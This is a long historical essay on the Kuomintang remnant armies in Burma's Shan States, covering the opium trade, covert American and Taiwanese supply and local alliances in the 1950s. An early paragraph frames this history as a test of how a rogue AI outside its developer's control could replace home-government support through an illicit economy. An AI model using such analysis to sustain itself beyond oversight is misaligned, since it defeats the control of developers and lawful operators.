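# The Kuomintang remnant armies in Burma and the opium economy

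## The Shan States, opium and the Chinese Nationalists before 1950

The Kuomintang remnant armies were Chinese Nationalist troops who retreated from Yunnan province into eastern Burma in the winter of 1949–50, as the Communists won the Chinese civil war. The Kuomintang (KMT), or Nationalists, had ruled the Republic of China on the mainland until 1949 and ruled it from Taiwan afterwards. Several thousand of its soldiers settled in the hills of Burma's Shan States, and some later moved into northern Thailand. They supported themselves through opium, levies from villagers and covert help from Taiwan, the United States and Thailand.

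A state normally pays, supplies and commands its army abroad. These troops had lost most of that support, and their history is a test of how far an illicit local economy can replace a home government. The same question is relevant to a rogue AI, meaning an AI system that acts outside the control of its developer or any lawful operator, because it would have no home society behind it.

### The hills and their rulers

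The Shan States, today Shan State in Myanmar, cover about 60,000 square miles along the borders with China, Laos and Thailand. Rivers running south from Tibet have cut the country into long ridges with flat valleys between them. Alfred McCoy's *The Politics of Heroin in Southeast Asia* (1972) describes how this terrain shaped where different peoples lived. The Shans, who speak a language close to Thai and are mostly Buddhist, grew irrigated rice on the valley floors. Their surplus supported towns and the courts of the princes who ruled the country. Wa, Lahu, Palaung and other peoples lived on the ridges, where they burned clearings in the forest to plant dry rice, tea and opium poppy, and moved on when the soil was exhausted. Opium was grown in the hills because the poppy needs cool air, which at this latitude means land above about three thousand feet.

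The Salween River runs north to south through the Shan States. The area east of the river, known as the trans-Salween, traded mainly with China and included two of the old opium districts, Kokang and the Wa hills. A third, Loi Maw, lay just west of the river.

Hereditary princes called saophas (sawbwas in Burmese) governed the valleys and claimed the hills around them. *The Rise of the Bo* (Buchanan 2017), a dissertation on the region's armed strongmen, puts their number after independence at 33. Their states ranged from about 20 to 12,000 square miles, and the largest, Kengtung, filled the south-eastern corner where Burma meets China, Laos and Thailand. Each saopha had his own ministers, district officials and police. His authority was weaker in the hills, where village leaders made a public show of submission in return for his promise of protection.

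The British, who annexed the region after 1886, kept this system because it was cheap. In November 1887 they sent out two columns of about 250 men each, which went from state to state persuading the princes that the empire was stronger than it looked. The British took control of foreign policy and the right to build railways, and recognised the saophas' power over internal affairs. They never set up a permanent administration in the Wa country east of the Salween, and they left it out when they grouped the principalities into the Federated Shan States in 1922.

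Burma became independent on 4 January 1948 with the saophas still in charge of local government. The new constitution gave Shan State the right to hold a referendum on secession after ten years. Within months the country was in civil war, as communists, mutinous soldiers, militias left over from the independence struggle and ethnic armies took up arms. Buchanan reproduces estimates that their combined strength rose from 3,000 in March 1948 to 15,000 that August and 45,500 by about 1950. Most of the fighting was elsewhere in Burma, but the Pa-O, a people of the southern Shan hills, rose against the saophas, and Karen and Kachin rebels also operated in the state.

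The central government had few means of holding so distant a province. The senior officials responsible for Shan State worked from Rangoon and did not move to Taunggyi, the state's administrative centre, until April 1951. Units of the Tatmadaw, the Burmese armed forces, were scattered across the country putting down revolts. When foreign troops appeared on the border, the saophas had to raise village levies in a hurry to help meet them. An intruding army could expect resistance, but no single authority could concentrate its forces in the eastern hills.

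### Opium before 1949

Records show opium in the Shan States by the 1830s. Before the Second World War, most hill farmers grew it to use themselves and to barter with travelling traders for rice, salt and household goods. In many places it served as money. The traders were largely Yunnanese Muslims, whose mule caravans had crossed these highlands since at least the eighteenth century. They brought salt, kerosene and sewing needles and left with opium, chillies and wildlife products.

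Repeated wars in south-west China then drove growers and merchants down the same routes. The growers planted poppy as their cash crop. The merchants opened shops in the uplands, gave credit where almost nobody else did, and linked the hill villages to the lowland markets. In Buchanan's view, the trafficking of the 1950s grew out of their networks.

Governments made their money from opium by selling it to consumers. The British began selling Indian opium through a state monopoly soon after they took Lower Burma in 1852. Also in 1852, the king of Siam, as Thailand was then called, set up a royal opium franchise under British pressure. In Burma, a law of 1878 confined sales to registered Chinese smokers and Indian opium eaters, and by 1939 opium brought in less than 1 per cent of colonial revenue. The Thai state, by contrast, depended on opium revenue. McCoy puts opium at 15 to 20 per cent of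 Thai tax revenue in the early twentieth century, and as late as 1930, after the government had closed almost 2,000 shops and dens, the remaining 837 served 89,000 customers a day.

Both monopolies sold imported opium at high prices, which made smuggling profitable. Smugglers brought enough cheaper opium overland from southern China into Thailand to determine the monopoly's prices there, which rose with distance from the northern frontier. A League of Nations commission reported in 1930 that 55,000 registered users in Burma bought opium from government shops, while another 45,000 used opium smuggled from China or the Shan States.

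Armed powers in the Shan hills were already living partly on opium before the remnant army arrived. In *Operation Paper*, a critical study named after the American programme that armed the remnant troops from late 1950, Scott (2010) points out that the British banned Shan opium from the rest of Burma but kept taxing the states that grew it. Scott reads this as tacit encouragement to sell to Thailand. The saophas also had reason to protect the crop, because they took a good part of the hill harvest as tribute and earned an important share of their personal income from exports to Thailand and Lower Burma.

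The princes held out for years before they accepted the Shan States Opium Act of 1923. Officials then registered growers and tried to buy up the whole crop. According to McCoy, the harvest fell from 37 tons in 1926 to eight tons in 1936, but the campaign was unpopular and the British soon dropped it. In 1937, Britain separated Burma from India. Maule (2002) explains in *British Policy Discussions on the Opium Question in the Federated Shan States* that other countries would now expect the new Government of Burma to honour the international opium agreements, and the trans-Salween crop made this difficult.

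Opium production was small by later standards, and the great increase came after 1950. Buchanan gives 12.7 tons for Burma in 1939, seven for Siam in 1923 and seven for Laos in 1940. The Thai monopoly alone imported 32 tons in 1938, two and a half times Burma's estimated crop. Buchanan warns that these figures come from different bodies using different methods. The Burmese ones are especially doubtful because so much poppy grew where officials seldom went. McCoy's estimate for just after the war is also low, at less than eighty tons a year for Burma, Thailand and Laos combined.

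One reason for the small crop was that poppy was risky to grow. Heavy rain, drought or wind could ruin a field, and a family that had planted poppy in place of food then went hungry, so farmers who lived close to subsistence were slow to specialise. The other reason was the supply from Yunnan. The province grew a vast quantity of opium too far from China's coastal cities to sell much there, and smugglers took nearly all of it south. Southeast Asia's smokers did not need a large Burmese harvest while that supply lasted. By 1949 the routes, merchants and customers were in place, and the Nationalists were about to lose Yunnan, the main source of cheap opium.

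### The 93rd Division and the Thai Northern Army

Some Nationalist troops knew Kengtung before they retreated there. In December 1941 Chiang Kai-shek, the Nationalist leader, offered Britain Chinese soldiers to help defend Burma, including the rest of the 93rd Division, which already had one regiment on the frontier. The Chinese asked that their men live off the land. By the following summer Japan had driven the British out, and Thailand, now Japan's ally, had occupied part of Burma. WW2 North Thailand's *Saharat Thai Doem* dates the Japanese capture of Kengtung town to 28 May 1942 and the raising of the Thai flag there to 5 June. The occupying force was Thailand's Northern Army, also called the Phayap Army.

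Opium may have been one motive for the occupation. When Thailand declared war on Britain in January 1942, it cut its opium monopoly off from foreign suppliers. Scott argues that Shan opium then became the monopoly's only source, but this probably overstates the dependence, since caravans from Yunnan kept supplying Thai users throughout the war. Still, control of Kengtung gave the Northern Army access to poppy country when the Thai state badly needed opium.

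In January 1943 the Thais pushed the remaining Chinese troops back across the border into Yunnan and began making peace with them. Phibun, the Thai premier, had started to doubt that Japan would win and wanted a private channel to the Chinese. His army released some prisoners, and a ceasefire followed. The Chinese units across the border included the 93rd Division, headquartered at Meng Hai, just inside Yunnan. When a Thai colonel working for the Office of Strategic Services (OSS), the American wartime intelligence agency, visited in early 1944, he learned that the informal truce was already a year old and that Thai officers maintained it with gifts of whisky, cigarettes and guns.

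Scott goes further, arguing that the two sides came to terms so quickly because both were in the same opium business. There is a good deal of evidence that Chinese generals and officials were involved in the trade. An OSS observer reported that the Yunnan generals Lung Yun and Lu Han were smuggling opium into Burma and Thailand. McCoy writes that the Nationalist government sold enormous quantities of raw opium to the Japanese army while the two were at war. According to Scott's endnotes, Americans knew that agents of Tai Li, the Nationalist intelligence chief, guarded large opium convoys. The endnotes also include a denial from Lung Yun's son, who said his father's government had merely taxed opium, as governments there had done for a century.

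The evidence for opium dealings between the two armies is thinner. The recorded gifts are whisky and guns, and the archival history Scott uses for the negotiations does not mention opium. Scott attributes the omission to tact. A shared trade is likely, given who controlled the growing areas and the roads, but the evidence is circumstantial. The personal connection is better established, and it mattered later because Thailand's military rulers from 1947 onwards had served in the Northern Army.

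The Special Operations Executive (SOE), Britain's wartime sabotage service, had teams working in the eastern Shan States from 1944. In reports quoted by the history site SOE in Burma (2019), its officers wrote that the 93rd Division lived comfortably in the Kengtung area from mid-1942 to the end of 1944 by taking what it wanted. One report listed forty villages that Chinese bandits had wholly or partly destroyed in Kengtung and neighbouring Manglun, including a small one where they killed 52 people and only eleven survived. The division enrolled these bandits as guerrillas.

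The dates are hard to reconcile with a Chinese withdrawal in January 1943. The most likely explanation is that the division kept its headquarters in Yunnan and continued to use the border districts. One British report describes the Chinese as occupying Mong Yawng, in the east of Kengtung. The British officers were also hostile witnesses, since they suspected the Chinese of wanting to annex the territory. They had some grounds for suspicion, because a Chinese officer whom they asked to withdraw produced a map that placed most of the northern Shan States in China.

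Hunger explains part of this conduct. Chinese armies were badly supplied after years of war, and the British had known that the troops would feed themselves locally. But the reports accuse the division of looting, which they distinguish from requisitioning food. The division was therefore living off Kengtung years before any Nationalist force lost its government.

### The collapse in Yunnan

At the end of 1949 the Communist People's Liberation Army (PLA) opened a general offensive in Yunnan. Lu Han, by then chairman of the province, went over to the Communists, and the Nationalist position there collapsed. According to *KMT Troops and the Border Consolidation Process in Northern Thailand* (Cui, 2022), by 24 February 1950 the PLA had destroyed most of the Nationalist units in the province and the rest had stopped fighting.

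Two columns of Nationalist soldiers escaped towards Burma. Li Guohui, who commanded a regiment of the Eighth Army, led out more than 2,000 men. Another 2,500 or so came from the 93rd Division, then part of the 26th Army. Outsiders later called the whole force the "93rd Division", which can give the impression that all of it had spent the war around Kengtung, when only the second column came from the unit that had.

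Buchanan describes the Nationalist soldiers as unwelcome intruders who arrived with little access to food or arms. Their main local advantage was language. Many Lahu, Wa and Akha villagers near the border used the Yunnanese dialect of Chinese to talk to one another and to outsiders, so soldiers from Yunnan could bargain, recruit and give orders in hills where Burmese officers often needed interpreters.

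### What a home government supplies

A home government, or metropole, is the state or society that supplies, commands and protects a force abroad. It provides six things.

- Money. A treasury pays the soldiers' wages even when they are stationed in a district too poor to tax.
- Food. Army depots send rice to a garrison whose neighbours have none to spare.
- Weapons. Arsenals, or allies of the government, provide rifles and ammunition that hill villages cannot make.
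- Recruits. Conscription replaces the dead and the deserters, as the Nationalists could replace theirs from Yunnan until they lost the province.
- Command and purpose. A government chooses the general and tells him what the war is for. The government on Taiwan did both when it sent General Li Mi to reorganise the men in Burma for a return to the mainland.
- Protection. A state gives its troops somewhere to retreat to and diplomats to speak for them. When the Thais drove the Chinese out of Kengtung in January 1943, the 93rd Division could fall back on Yunnan and negotiate from there.

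Few armies get everything they need, and Nationalist divisions in the 1940s got less than most. The 93rd Division had a chain of command, a country to retreat to and a government with powerful allies. But it took much of its food from Kengtung, and British officers heard reports of Chinese troops in Burma selling American weapons to local people. The remnant army of 1950 is therefore best compared with a force that had always had to provide for itself in part. In February 1950 it lost Yunnan, along with the recruits, revenue and safe ground that the province had provided.

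## 1950 to 1952: the stranded troops gain American and Taiwanese backing

### From Kunming to Tachilek

The retreat began in Kunming, the capital of Yunnan, where Lu Han arrested Li Mi and Yu Chengwan, the commanders of the Eighth and 26th Armies, on 9 December 1949. The two armies attacked the city to free them, according to *五0年代穩定國家的力量* (劉 and 鄒, 2022), a study from Taiwan's army staff college. Lu Han released Yu, who cut his army's communications and marched it south on 21 December. The siege then collapsed.

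The Defence Ministry then let the generals choose between fighting on in southern Yunnan, flying to Hainan island and crossing into Vietnam. The 26th Army chose Hainan. One group flew out in January 1950, but Communist troops reached the edge of the airfield before a second could leave, and most of the army fled to Vietnam. Part of its 93rd Division turned towards Burma. The Eighth Army stayed to fight and lost its main force. Only Li Guohui's 709th Regiment escaped across the border into Burma.

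The earlier figure of about 4,500 men for the two columns may overstate the force that assembled in Burma. 劉 and 鄒 count about 1,400 regulars in the two columns together. Another 700 or 800 militiamen from southern Yunnan joined them, including veterans of China's wartime campaign in Burma who had settled near the border. Deaths and desertions on the march could explain the gap.

The groups met in late February and early March around Tachilek, a town in Kengtung on the Thai border. They called themselves the Restoration Force and formed three columns, one for each regiment and one for the militia. The 93rd Division's chief of staff took command, but he left for Taiwan in late April and Li Guohui replaced him.

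### Living without a sponsor

For most of 1950, Taiwan sent the troops little besides instructions. The Defence Ministry told them not to surrender their weapons to anyone, to take in stragglers from Yunnan and to supply themselves by raiding behind Communist lines. They were in no condition to raid Yunnan. According to 劉 and 鄒, they got by on help from Chinese residents of the area and whatever they could negotiate locally.

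Li Mi, who was free by then, looked for money in Thailand. TIME's *BURMA* reported that he went to Bangkok to ask wealthy Chinese merchants for arms and supplies. The troops were probably already earning some money from opium, since they had settled near an established opium trade.

In August 1950 the troops were short of ammunition, money and supplies. In an American telegram that month, *The Chargé in China (Strong) to the Secretary of State*, Strong (1950) reported a conversation in Taipei with Yeh, the Nationalist foreign minister. Yeh said that Taiwan had offered Thailand American dollars for ammunition, but the Thais had refused after considering it for ten days. France had declined to let the troops into Laos. One of Burma's rebel groups had given them ammunition and proposed a joint attack on Moulmein, a port in the south. Li Mi's officers were demanding money and supplies from the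 Nationalist embassy in Bangkok.

Taiwan could not command the force either. Messages arrived slowly, and Yeh was still hoping to set up an illegal radio station near Chiang Mai, in northern Thailand. Li Mi had threatened to resign if Taipei ordered him to talk the men into surrendering. Yeh agreed with Strong that the government had no control over the troops. He added that if Burma took the matter to the United Nations, Taiwan could reply that the soldiers had disobeyed orders and that the Burmese were free to attack them.

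The Burmese were already trying to remove the Nationalists by force, because their government feared that the PLA would otherwise cross the border to deal with them and then stay. Air attacks began on 13 June. According to 劉 and 鄒, Nationalist machine-gunners shot down the Burmese air force commander's plane the next day, and ground assaults on 16 and 26 June failed. On 3 July Li Guohui's men raided the Burmese gun positions, captured ten guns and used them against the Burmese. 劉 and 鄒 write to honour these soldiers, and their account contains hardly any Nationalist setbacks. In other accounts, the Burmese army took Tachilek within weeks and drove the Nationalists out.

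A bargain between the two armies would explain why both could claim to have won. Shan Herald's *The Secret Army*, a review of Richard Gibson and Wenhua Chen's history of the force, quotes their finding that some understanding with Ne Win, the Burmese army commander, seems to have preceded the move. Li Guohui described such a deal in detail, and other veterans told Gibson and Chen about it. Under the deal they described, the Nationalists could stay in a remote part of Kengtung if they avoided Beijing's attention, and Ne Win could announce a victory and return to fighting Burma's own rebels. 劉 and 鄒 add that the Burmese offered food if the troops went into the hills. The evidence comes mostly from the Nationalist side, but the terms would have suited the Burmese government, which was fighting several other wars.

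On 21 August 1950 the force left Tachilek for Mong Hsat, which became its headquarters. The town lies in a basin ringed by hills, with about 60 square miles of rice land, and is close enough to Thailand for mule trains to reach it.

Some American help may have arrived before this. Scott quotes the historian Daniel Fineman, who writes that the United States began sending arms soon after April 1950. Scott also cites William Corson, a former Marine intelligence officer, who claimed that American agents flew Nationalist soldiers into northern Burma late that summer. Any early deliveries must have been small, because Yeh was still looking for an ammunition supplier in August. The spring and summer of 1950 are therefore a fair but short test of whether the troops could survive without a sponsor. They found enough food to stay together and enough ammunition to hold off a weak and distracted army,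 but they had no dependable way to replace the ammunition they used.

### Operation Paper

The United States backed the force because of the Korean War. In April 1950 the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the American armed services, recommended covert help for anti-Communist forces in Asia. War broke out in Korea in June, and Washington sent General Graves Erskine to Southeast Asia to seek support from governments there. Li Mi arranged to meet him through the Nationalist military attaché in Bangkok, and the first of three rounds of talks took place on 8 September. 劉 and 鄒 write that the Americans agreed to help but, to avoid breaking international law, would airdrop supplies inside China only after the troops had crossed the border.

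Chinese soldiers entered the Korean War that autumn, and the Office of Policy Coordination (OPC) proposed arming Li Mi's men and sending them into Yunnan, so that Beijing would have to keep troops there that it could otherwise use in Korea. The OPC ran covert operations and was only then coming under the control of the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA). Walter Bedell Smith, the new director of the CIA, thought the plan too risky, but President Truman overruled him in November 1950. Deliveries under Operation Paper began early in 1951.

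Few American officials knew that the United States was backing the troops. The embassies in Burma and Thailand found out well into 1951, first from the British and later from Phibun, the Thai premier. The historian Victor Kaufman, whom Scott quotes, searched the Truman Library, the National Archives and the published diplomatic papers but could not establish whether Secretary of State Dean Acheson knew. So American diplomats in Rangoon were telling the Burmese that the United States wanted the troops gone while another part of their government was arming them.

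Scott suspects that some of the planners also meant to revive the regional opium trade, which had paid for Nationalist networks across Southeast Asia. He bases this on the planners' business connections and concedes that no one can settle the question from the available archives. The Korean War is enough to explain the decision without this motive.

The supply line had three main parts.

- Civil Air Transport (CAT) carried the weapons. Claire Chennault, an American general who had fought for China against Japan, founded the airline after the war. The CAT Association, its veterans' group, dates its first contract flying for the CIA to October 1949. In March 1950 the CIA paid $350,000 towards the airline's debts, $400,000 for future operations and $1 million for an option to buy it. CAT's planes brought American arms from Okinawa to Thailand.
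- Sea Supply, a CIA front company, received them in Bangkok. Paul Helliwell, a lawyer who had served in wartime intelligence in Yunnan, had registered it in Miami.
- The Thai police moved the cargo to the Burmese border with CIA help. Their chief, Phao Sriyanon, was a veteran of the wartime Northern Army.

Supplies also came by parachute. McCoy writes that unmarked transport planes were making at least five drops a week around Mong Hsat in early 1951. TIME described big green planes landing on an airfield that Li Mi's men had built there, but regular landings probably came later, since 劉 and 鄒 record the first test landing on 31 March 1952.

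Cui gives the only itemised list of American weapons: 2,000 carbines, 1,000 rifles and 200 machine guns. That is 3,200 weapons for an army that sent more than 8,000 men into Yunnan in 1951, although the soldiers also had the arms they had carried out of China. The Americans later added cash, paying $75,000 a month from September 1951. If the force then had about 14,000 men, as 劉 and 鄒 believe, this was a little over five dollars per man each month.

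American backing also gave Taiwan a way to restore its authority. In January 1951 the Defence Ministry reorganised the force as the Yunnan Anti-Communist National Salvation Army, with Li Mi as commander-in-chief. Both old regiments became divisions, at least on paper, and Li Guohui received command of one. The divisions answered to Lü Guoquan, the new commander of the 26th Army, who had useful connections in Burma. According to Shan Herald, his wife was related to Sao Shwe Thaike, a Shan prince and the country's first president.

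### The attacks on Yunnan

Li Mi's army set out from Mong Hsat in two columns on 14 and 16 April 1951, and both were inside Yunnan by 21 May. 劉 and 鄒 write that on 24 May the troops took four border counties, Cangyuan, Gengma, Shuangjiang and Lancang, and began to govern them. Cui dates the start of the attack to 15 May, probably because he counts from the border crossing, and puts the attacking force at more than 8,000. *Civil Air Transport (CAT)* (Cox, 1969), a secret CIA history by the man who had run the airline, mentions that James Stewart, an American operations officer for CAT, accompanied Li Mi into southern Yunnan. According to Scott, other CIA advisers died there.

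The army held its ground for about two months, until three PLA divisions counter-attacked in July and drove it back into Burma. Scott, drawing on earlier histories, writes that Li Mi's troops never got more than about sixty miles into China and suffered heavy casualties, though he gives no number. He says local militia did much of the fighting against them, whereas Cui credits the regular army. Both may be right, since militia could have met the first advance and regular troops could have ended it.

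Li Mi tried again on a smaller scale. Scott reports that McCoy counts three invasions in 1951 and 1952, while the journalist Bertil Lintner counts seven, probably because they differ on how large a raid had to be to count. The last serious attempt, in August 1952, also failed with heavy losses.

劉 and 鄒 think the army had too few weapons and received them in small batches. More than half of its units were new. Many recruits had joined along the way and went into battle without training, under officers who had never worked together. The Defence Ministry had planned for guerrilla war on the mainland by small local bands whose members kept up their ordinary work, and had warned against massing troops or setting up bases. Li Mi instead massed his troops and occupied county towns, which gave the PLA a target.

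The plan also depended on an anti-Communist uprising in Yunnan, which did not happen. A Nationalist official later told a British diplomat that the army had expected anti-Communist support to grow rapidly once it entered the province. Without an uprising, Li Mi could not replace his losses inside China or feed his troops through a long campaign there. Even a better-armed force of 8,000 would have struggled against an opponent that could bring in whole divisions by land.

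Defeat made the army more of a burden on its hosts. In January 1952, Day relayed a Burmese minister's complaint that the troops were preying on the countryside and that another 900 had just arrived (*The Chargé in Burma (Day) to the Department of State*, 1952). He also reported the minister's statement that the chiefs of the Wa hills were furious with the soldiers who had fled there from Yunnan. The Burmese wanted American help, so they had reason to stress the damage, but the complaint is consistent with an army that had returned beaten and hungry to districts with little food to spare.

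### The end of American supply

American support tapered off between the summer of 1951 and the spring of 1952. Gibson and Chen, as quoted by Shan Herald, write that the Americans ended supply operations in 1951. The American ambassador Henry Byroade told Ne Win in 1964 that support had run from January to August 1951. 劉 and 鄒, however, date the monthly payments from September 1951 to April 1952. The simplest explanation for these dates is that the weapons stopped after the defeat in Yunnan and the money continued for some months. Byroade also had a diplomatic reason to make the programme sound short.

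Official statements from the time are unreliable. In January 1952, Acheson (1952) wrote in *The Secretary of State to the Embassy in Burma* that the flow of arms had ended or become insignificant and that his department could find no American citizens involved. Cox's history contradicts the second claim. In a telegram that February, Acheson (1952) called the American position "beyond reproach" and told officials abroad to defend it. He also noted there that a United Nations inquiry might uncover links between the troops and Thai citizens. Acheson may have been deceived by his own government or may have helped deceive Burma's, and the records do not settle which.

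Other diplomats had stopped believing the denials. The British Foreign Office's map of the summer's fighting, *KMT operations Burma Yunnan frontier* (1951), is in a file that also covers arms shipments through Thailand. In *The Ambassador in the United Kingdom (Gifford) to the Department of State* (1952), Gifford warned from London of persistent reports that Americans were still supplying the troops. French officials had complained that American pilots were flying planes from Taiwan to Bangkok and refuelling in Indochina.

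According to Gifford's telegram, the programme had become a liability because more raids would achieve little in Yunnan and would give China an excuse to invade Burma. If China attacked Burma or Vietnam, the United States would want Asian governments, especially India's, to condemn it, and they would be less willing to do so while Washington seemed to be sponsoring raids itself. Pressure rose in late January 1952, when Beijing offered to send troops to help Burma expel the Nationalists and Burma's foreign minister accused the United States, Thailand and Taiwan at the United Nations of secretly supporting them. 劉 and 鄒 attribute the end of the payments to this pressure. There was also no longer a military case for the raids, since they had drawn no significant Chinese force away from Korea. Kaufman's *Trouble in the Golden Triangle* (2001) describes how Washington first valued the troops as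 a means of containing communism but by 1953 considered them a threat to that policy.

### What Taiwan went on sending

Taiwan now became the army's main outside supporter. Li Mi blamed the defeat on a shortage of weapons and training, and in December 1951 he opened a military school at Mong Hsat called the Anti-Communist and Resist-Russia University. Courses lasted three months to a year and a half and covered subjects such as finance, signals and machine guns. Unit commanders taught there alongside officers sent from Taiwan. According to 劉 and 鄒, more than 2,800 students graduated in eighteen months, among them young Chinese from Burma, Thailand and Laos.

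Between 1 April 1952 and 27 August 1953, Taiwan sent thirty flights carrying about 40 tonnes of supplies, including weapons, ammunition, explosives, radios, medical stores and recreational equipment. This came to little more than three kilograms a man for an army of 12,000. The flights could never have fed the army, so Taiwan gave priority to scarce modern weapons and ammunition, which rescued units that had almost run out of cartridges. Taipei found even this much expensive. The flights also caused political difficulties. In April 1953 a U.S. State Department (1953) telegram from Taipei reported that Nationalist officers thought Burma was exploiting American pressure to get the flights stopped.

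Taiwan's cash payments are harder to measure, but papers captured by Burmese troops show how short of money the units were. Ba Maung (1953) supplied English translations of these papers in *Complaint by the Union of Burma regarding aggression against it*, a collection that Burma sent to the United Nations. Under a July 1951 order for a five-week training course, the army would advance the cost of the trainees' board and deduct it from their pay, while guerrillas would contribute three rupees a month. In November 1952 an officer told a subordinate that their funds had not arrived and that they would have to "devise ways and means" themselves. He suggested that the messenger borrow money for food from a friend.

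Under a battalion's written plan from about the same time, the men were to get supplies locally, with the villagers' consent if possible, and to ask the headman before borrowing furniture. If the Burmese attacked, the men were to rob government treasuries and stores. Burma selected these documents to prove that Taiwan was behind the army, so the references to late funds and borrowed food are more believable because they didn't help that case. The orders about consent are weaker evidence of how the soldiers behaved. Foley, a historian of the crisis, describes the soldiers as levying "taxes" and preying on villages for recruits and supplies.

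The captured papers also contain good evidence that Taipei directed the army politically. Chiang Kai-shek wrote to Li Mi's men in January 1951 to praise their loyalty, and his son Chiang Ching-kuo sent encouragement a year later. A regimental order of May 1952 passed on instructions from the chief of the general staff, and the army sent political officers to Taiwan for training. The government had conceded in August 1950 that it did not control the troops. It was now issuing them orders and training their political officers, although it still could not pay the troops reliably.

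### How large the army grew

The estimates all show rapid growth but differ widely. The higher figures below come from 劉 and 鄒 for early 1950 and late 1951, and from Cui for the other dates.

| Date | Lower estimate | Higher estimate |
|---|---|---|
| March 1950 | 1,500 | about 2,200 |
| End of 1950 | – | about 10,000 |
| April–May 1951 | just over 4,000 | more than 8,000 in the Yunnan attack alone |
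| End of 1951 | 6,000 | more than 14,000 |
| 1952–53 | about 12,000 | 30,000 to 40,000 |

The main difficulty in estimating the army's size is deciding who counted as a soldier. When American weapons appeared in early 1951, guerrilla bands from counties across western Yunnan joined Li Mi, some only by sending a representative. Such a band could add hundreds of names to the rolls without adding any troops at Mong Hsat. The army also recruited or conscripted Shan, Wa and Lahu villagers, some of whom served only temporarily. Li Mi had a motive to count them all, because he was asking two governments for arms and money.

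Cui's highest figure is for an army of three corps. It may be the strength those corps were meant to have, since it is hard to reconcile with the numbers at the evacuation of 1953–54. Cui reports that 6,568 troops left and about 5,000 stayed, a total of fewer than 12,000. 劉 and 鄒 give 6,750 evacuees, including families, and 3,000 to 4,000 men left behind. Some soldiers had surely died or gone home, but 20,000 are unlikely to have disappeared within a year. The best estimate for early 1953 is a core of about 12,000, with a looser following of part-time fighters and allies.

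Much of this growth came after the defeat in Yunnan, and some came after American supply had ended, so recruits were easier to replace than weapons. Refugees kept arriving from Yunnan, and villages within the army's reach could not easily refuse to supply men. But more soldiers needed more food, and the army was short of it by 1952.

### Guns for Karen rice

By the summer of 1952, Li Mi's army had spent several months making small, informal trades of weapons for food with the Karen rebels, who were fighting for their own state further south and had better access to rice. Gibson and Chen, quoted in Shan Herald, explain that food shortages drove the trade and that the army was running out of spare weapons to offer. Opium and village levies were bringing in money by this time, and rice grew around Mong Hsat, but together these were not enough to feed the troops.

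Under this arrangement, the army exchanged guns from the United States and Taiwan for food. It could not make more guns, and its sponsors had largely stopped sending them, so each exchange reduced its supply.

To make the trade more secure, Li Mi met the Karen commander, Saw Shwe, in Bangkok in March 1952 and agreed to exchange weapons for rice and military co-operation. Two months earlier, the State Department had told the Burmese that it had assurances Li Mi would not return to Burma or Thailand. In July Saw Shwe led a delegation that flew from Mong Hsat to Taipei to formalise the agreement.

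The Karens also offered a route to the sea. They and their allies, the Mons, controlled territory between the Shan hills and the Tenasserim coast in Burma's far south. Men and cargo from Taiwan could land on the coast and travel north overland, without relying on Thailand or costly flights. In August, Saw Shwe and one of Li Mi's deputies met in Chiang Mai and began planning Operation Earth, which was to deliver 166 tonnes of military cargo by sea, about four times as much as all thirty flights carried.

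That same month Taipei ordered Li Mi to break off relations with the Karens because the alliance was damaging Taiwan's standing abroad. Li Mi kept up the contacts and appealed to Chiang Kai-shek to let him stay in southern Burma and bring in men and supplies by sea, for which he still needed the government's ships. According to 劉 and 鄒, Chiang gave way.

His officers also sought other allies. The papers that Ba Maung submitted included orders for units to support the Karens and Mons and to warn the saophas that the Burmese government meant to abolish their rule. Friendly princes were useful because the army depended on their districts for food and recruits. The Karen alliance did the most damage to the Burmese state. Foley finds that by spring 1953 the Tatmadaw had committed so many troops against the Nationalists that it could no longer mount serious operations against other rebels.

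The attempt to supply Li Mi's army by sea failed. The cargo for Operation Earth left for the Tenasserim coast in early 1953 but returned to Taiwan undelivered, which Gibson and Chen call a disastrous setback for Li Mi. His army still had no port, and in March Burma took its complaint to the United Nations.

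## How the army made money from opium in the 1950s

Li Mi's army needed something it could sell in Thailand, and opium was the most valuable product of the Shan hills. Soldiers collected it from villages, took it south by mule and sold it across the border, where the chief of the Thai police was their most important buyer. The trade continued after American backing ended and gave the army an income that did not depend on Taiwan.

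### Collecting opium from the villages

Officers told their units to tax nearby villages and take payment in opium. Adrian Cowell, a documentary film-maker whom Buchanan quotes, wrote that villages had to fill quotas "under pain of death, usually that of the luckless headman". Elaine Lewis, an American missionary then living in eastern Shan State, reported in 1957 that soldiers sometimes executed the headman or burned the village when it could not pay.

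The army probably saved itself a good deal of work by making the headman responsible for the whole quota, which he had to divide among the households. Because the quota was fixed, the villagers also bore the risk of a bad harvest, when it took a much larger share of their crop. Lewis noted that villages short of opium bought it from others to pay the tax. The army's demands could therefore encourage planting even in places where its soldiers collected nothing.

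The army also bought opium, in hills where most trade was on credit. Chinese shopkeepers, whom villagers called *lao ban* ("boss"), lent rice to hungry families against the next opium crop. East of the Salween, water shortages often left households short of rice for three or four months a year. Buchanan, citing a United Nations report, gives interest rates of 10 to 20 per cent a month, so a six-month loan could cost more in simple interest than the rice was worth. After a poor harvest, the family owed more and had to plant more poppy to clear the debt. The merchants therefore had a claim on much of the crop before the harvest, and an army with cash could buy from them. It is unknown how much opium the army bought and how much it took as tax.

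The Kuomintang army had competitors in the opium trade. *An Examination of the Charges of Chinese Communist Involvement* (1956), a secret CIA memorandum on whether Beijing was running the region's drug trade, attributed the collection of opium to Shan officials and the ruling class, above all in Kengtung and the Wa states. It also described Burmese army officers who guarded opium runners or traded opium themselves. West of the Salween, government-licensed companies bought opium legally for sale inside Shan State until the mid-1960s.

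Censors removed several passages from the memorandum before its release, and the remaining text does not mention the KMT. It does describe caravans run by "Haws", refugees from Yunnan. About 1,500 of them were living in hill villages around Fang in northern Thailand in mid-1954. Some were probably soldiers or former soldiers, since the army drew many of its men from the same refugees.

### Mules and aircraft

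Mules carried most of the opium. *The Politics of Heroin in Southeast Asia* describes a 1967 caravan of 300 mules that carried sixteen tons, or a little over 50 kilos per mule. A load that size was worth about $3,000 at the Thai border in 1955, so merchants had good reason to fear bandits. The army could send armed men with its caravans. It could also wait for a safe road or a better price, because raw opium keeps for years.

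Aircraft may have carried some of the opium. According to VICE, planes from Taiwan and Bangkok brought troops and supplies to Mong Hsat and left with opium. CounterPunch's *The US Opium Wars* (2017) says Civil Air Transport pilots took Li Mi's opium to Bangkok on their return flights. It dates one such trip to 1951, when planes probably could not yet land at Mong Hsat, though they could have picked up opium at airfields in northern Thailand.

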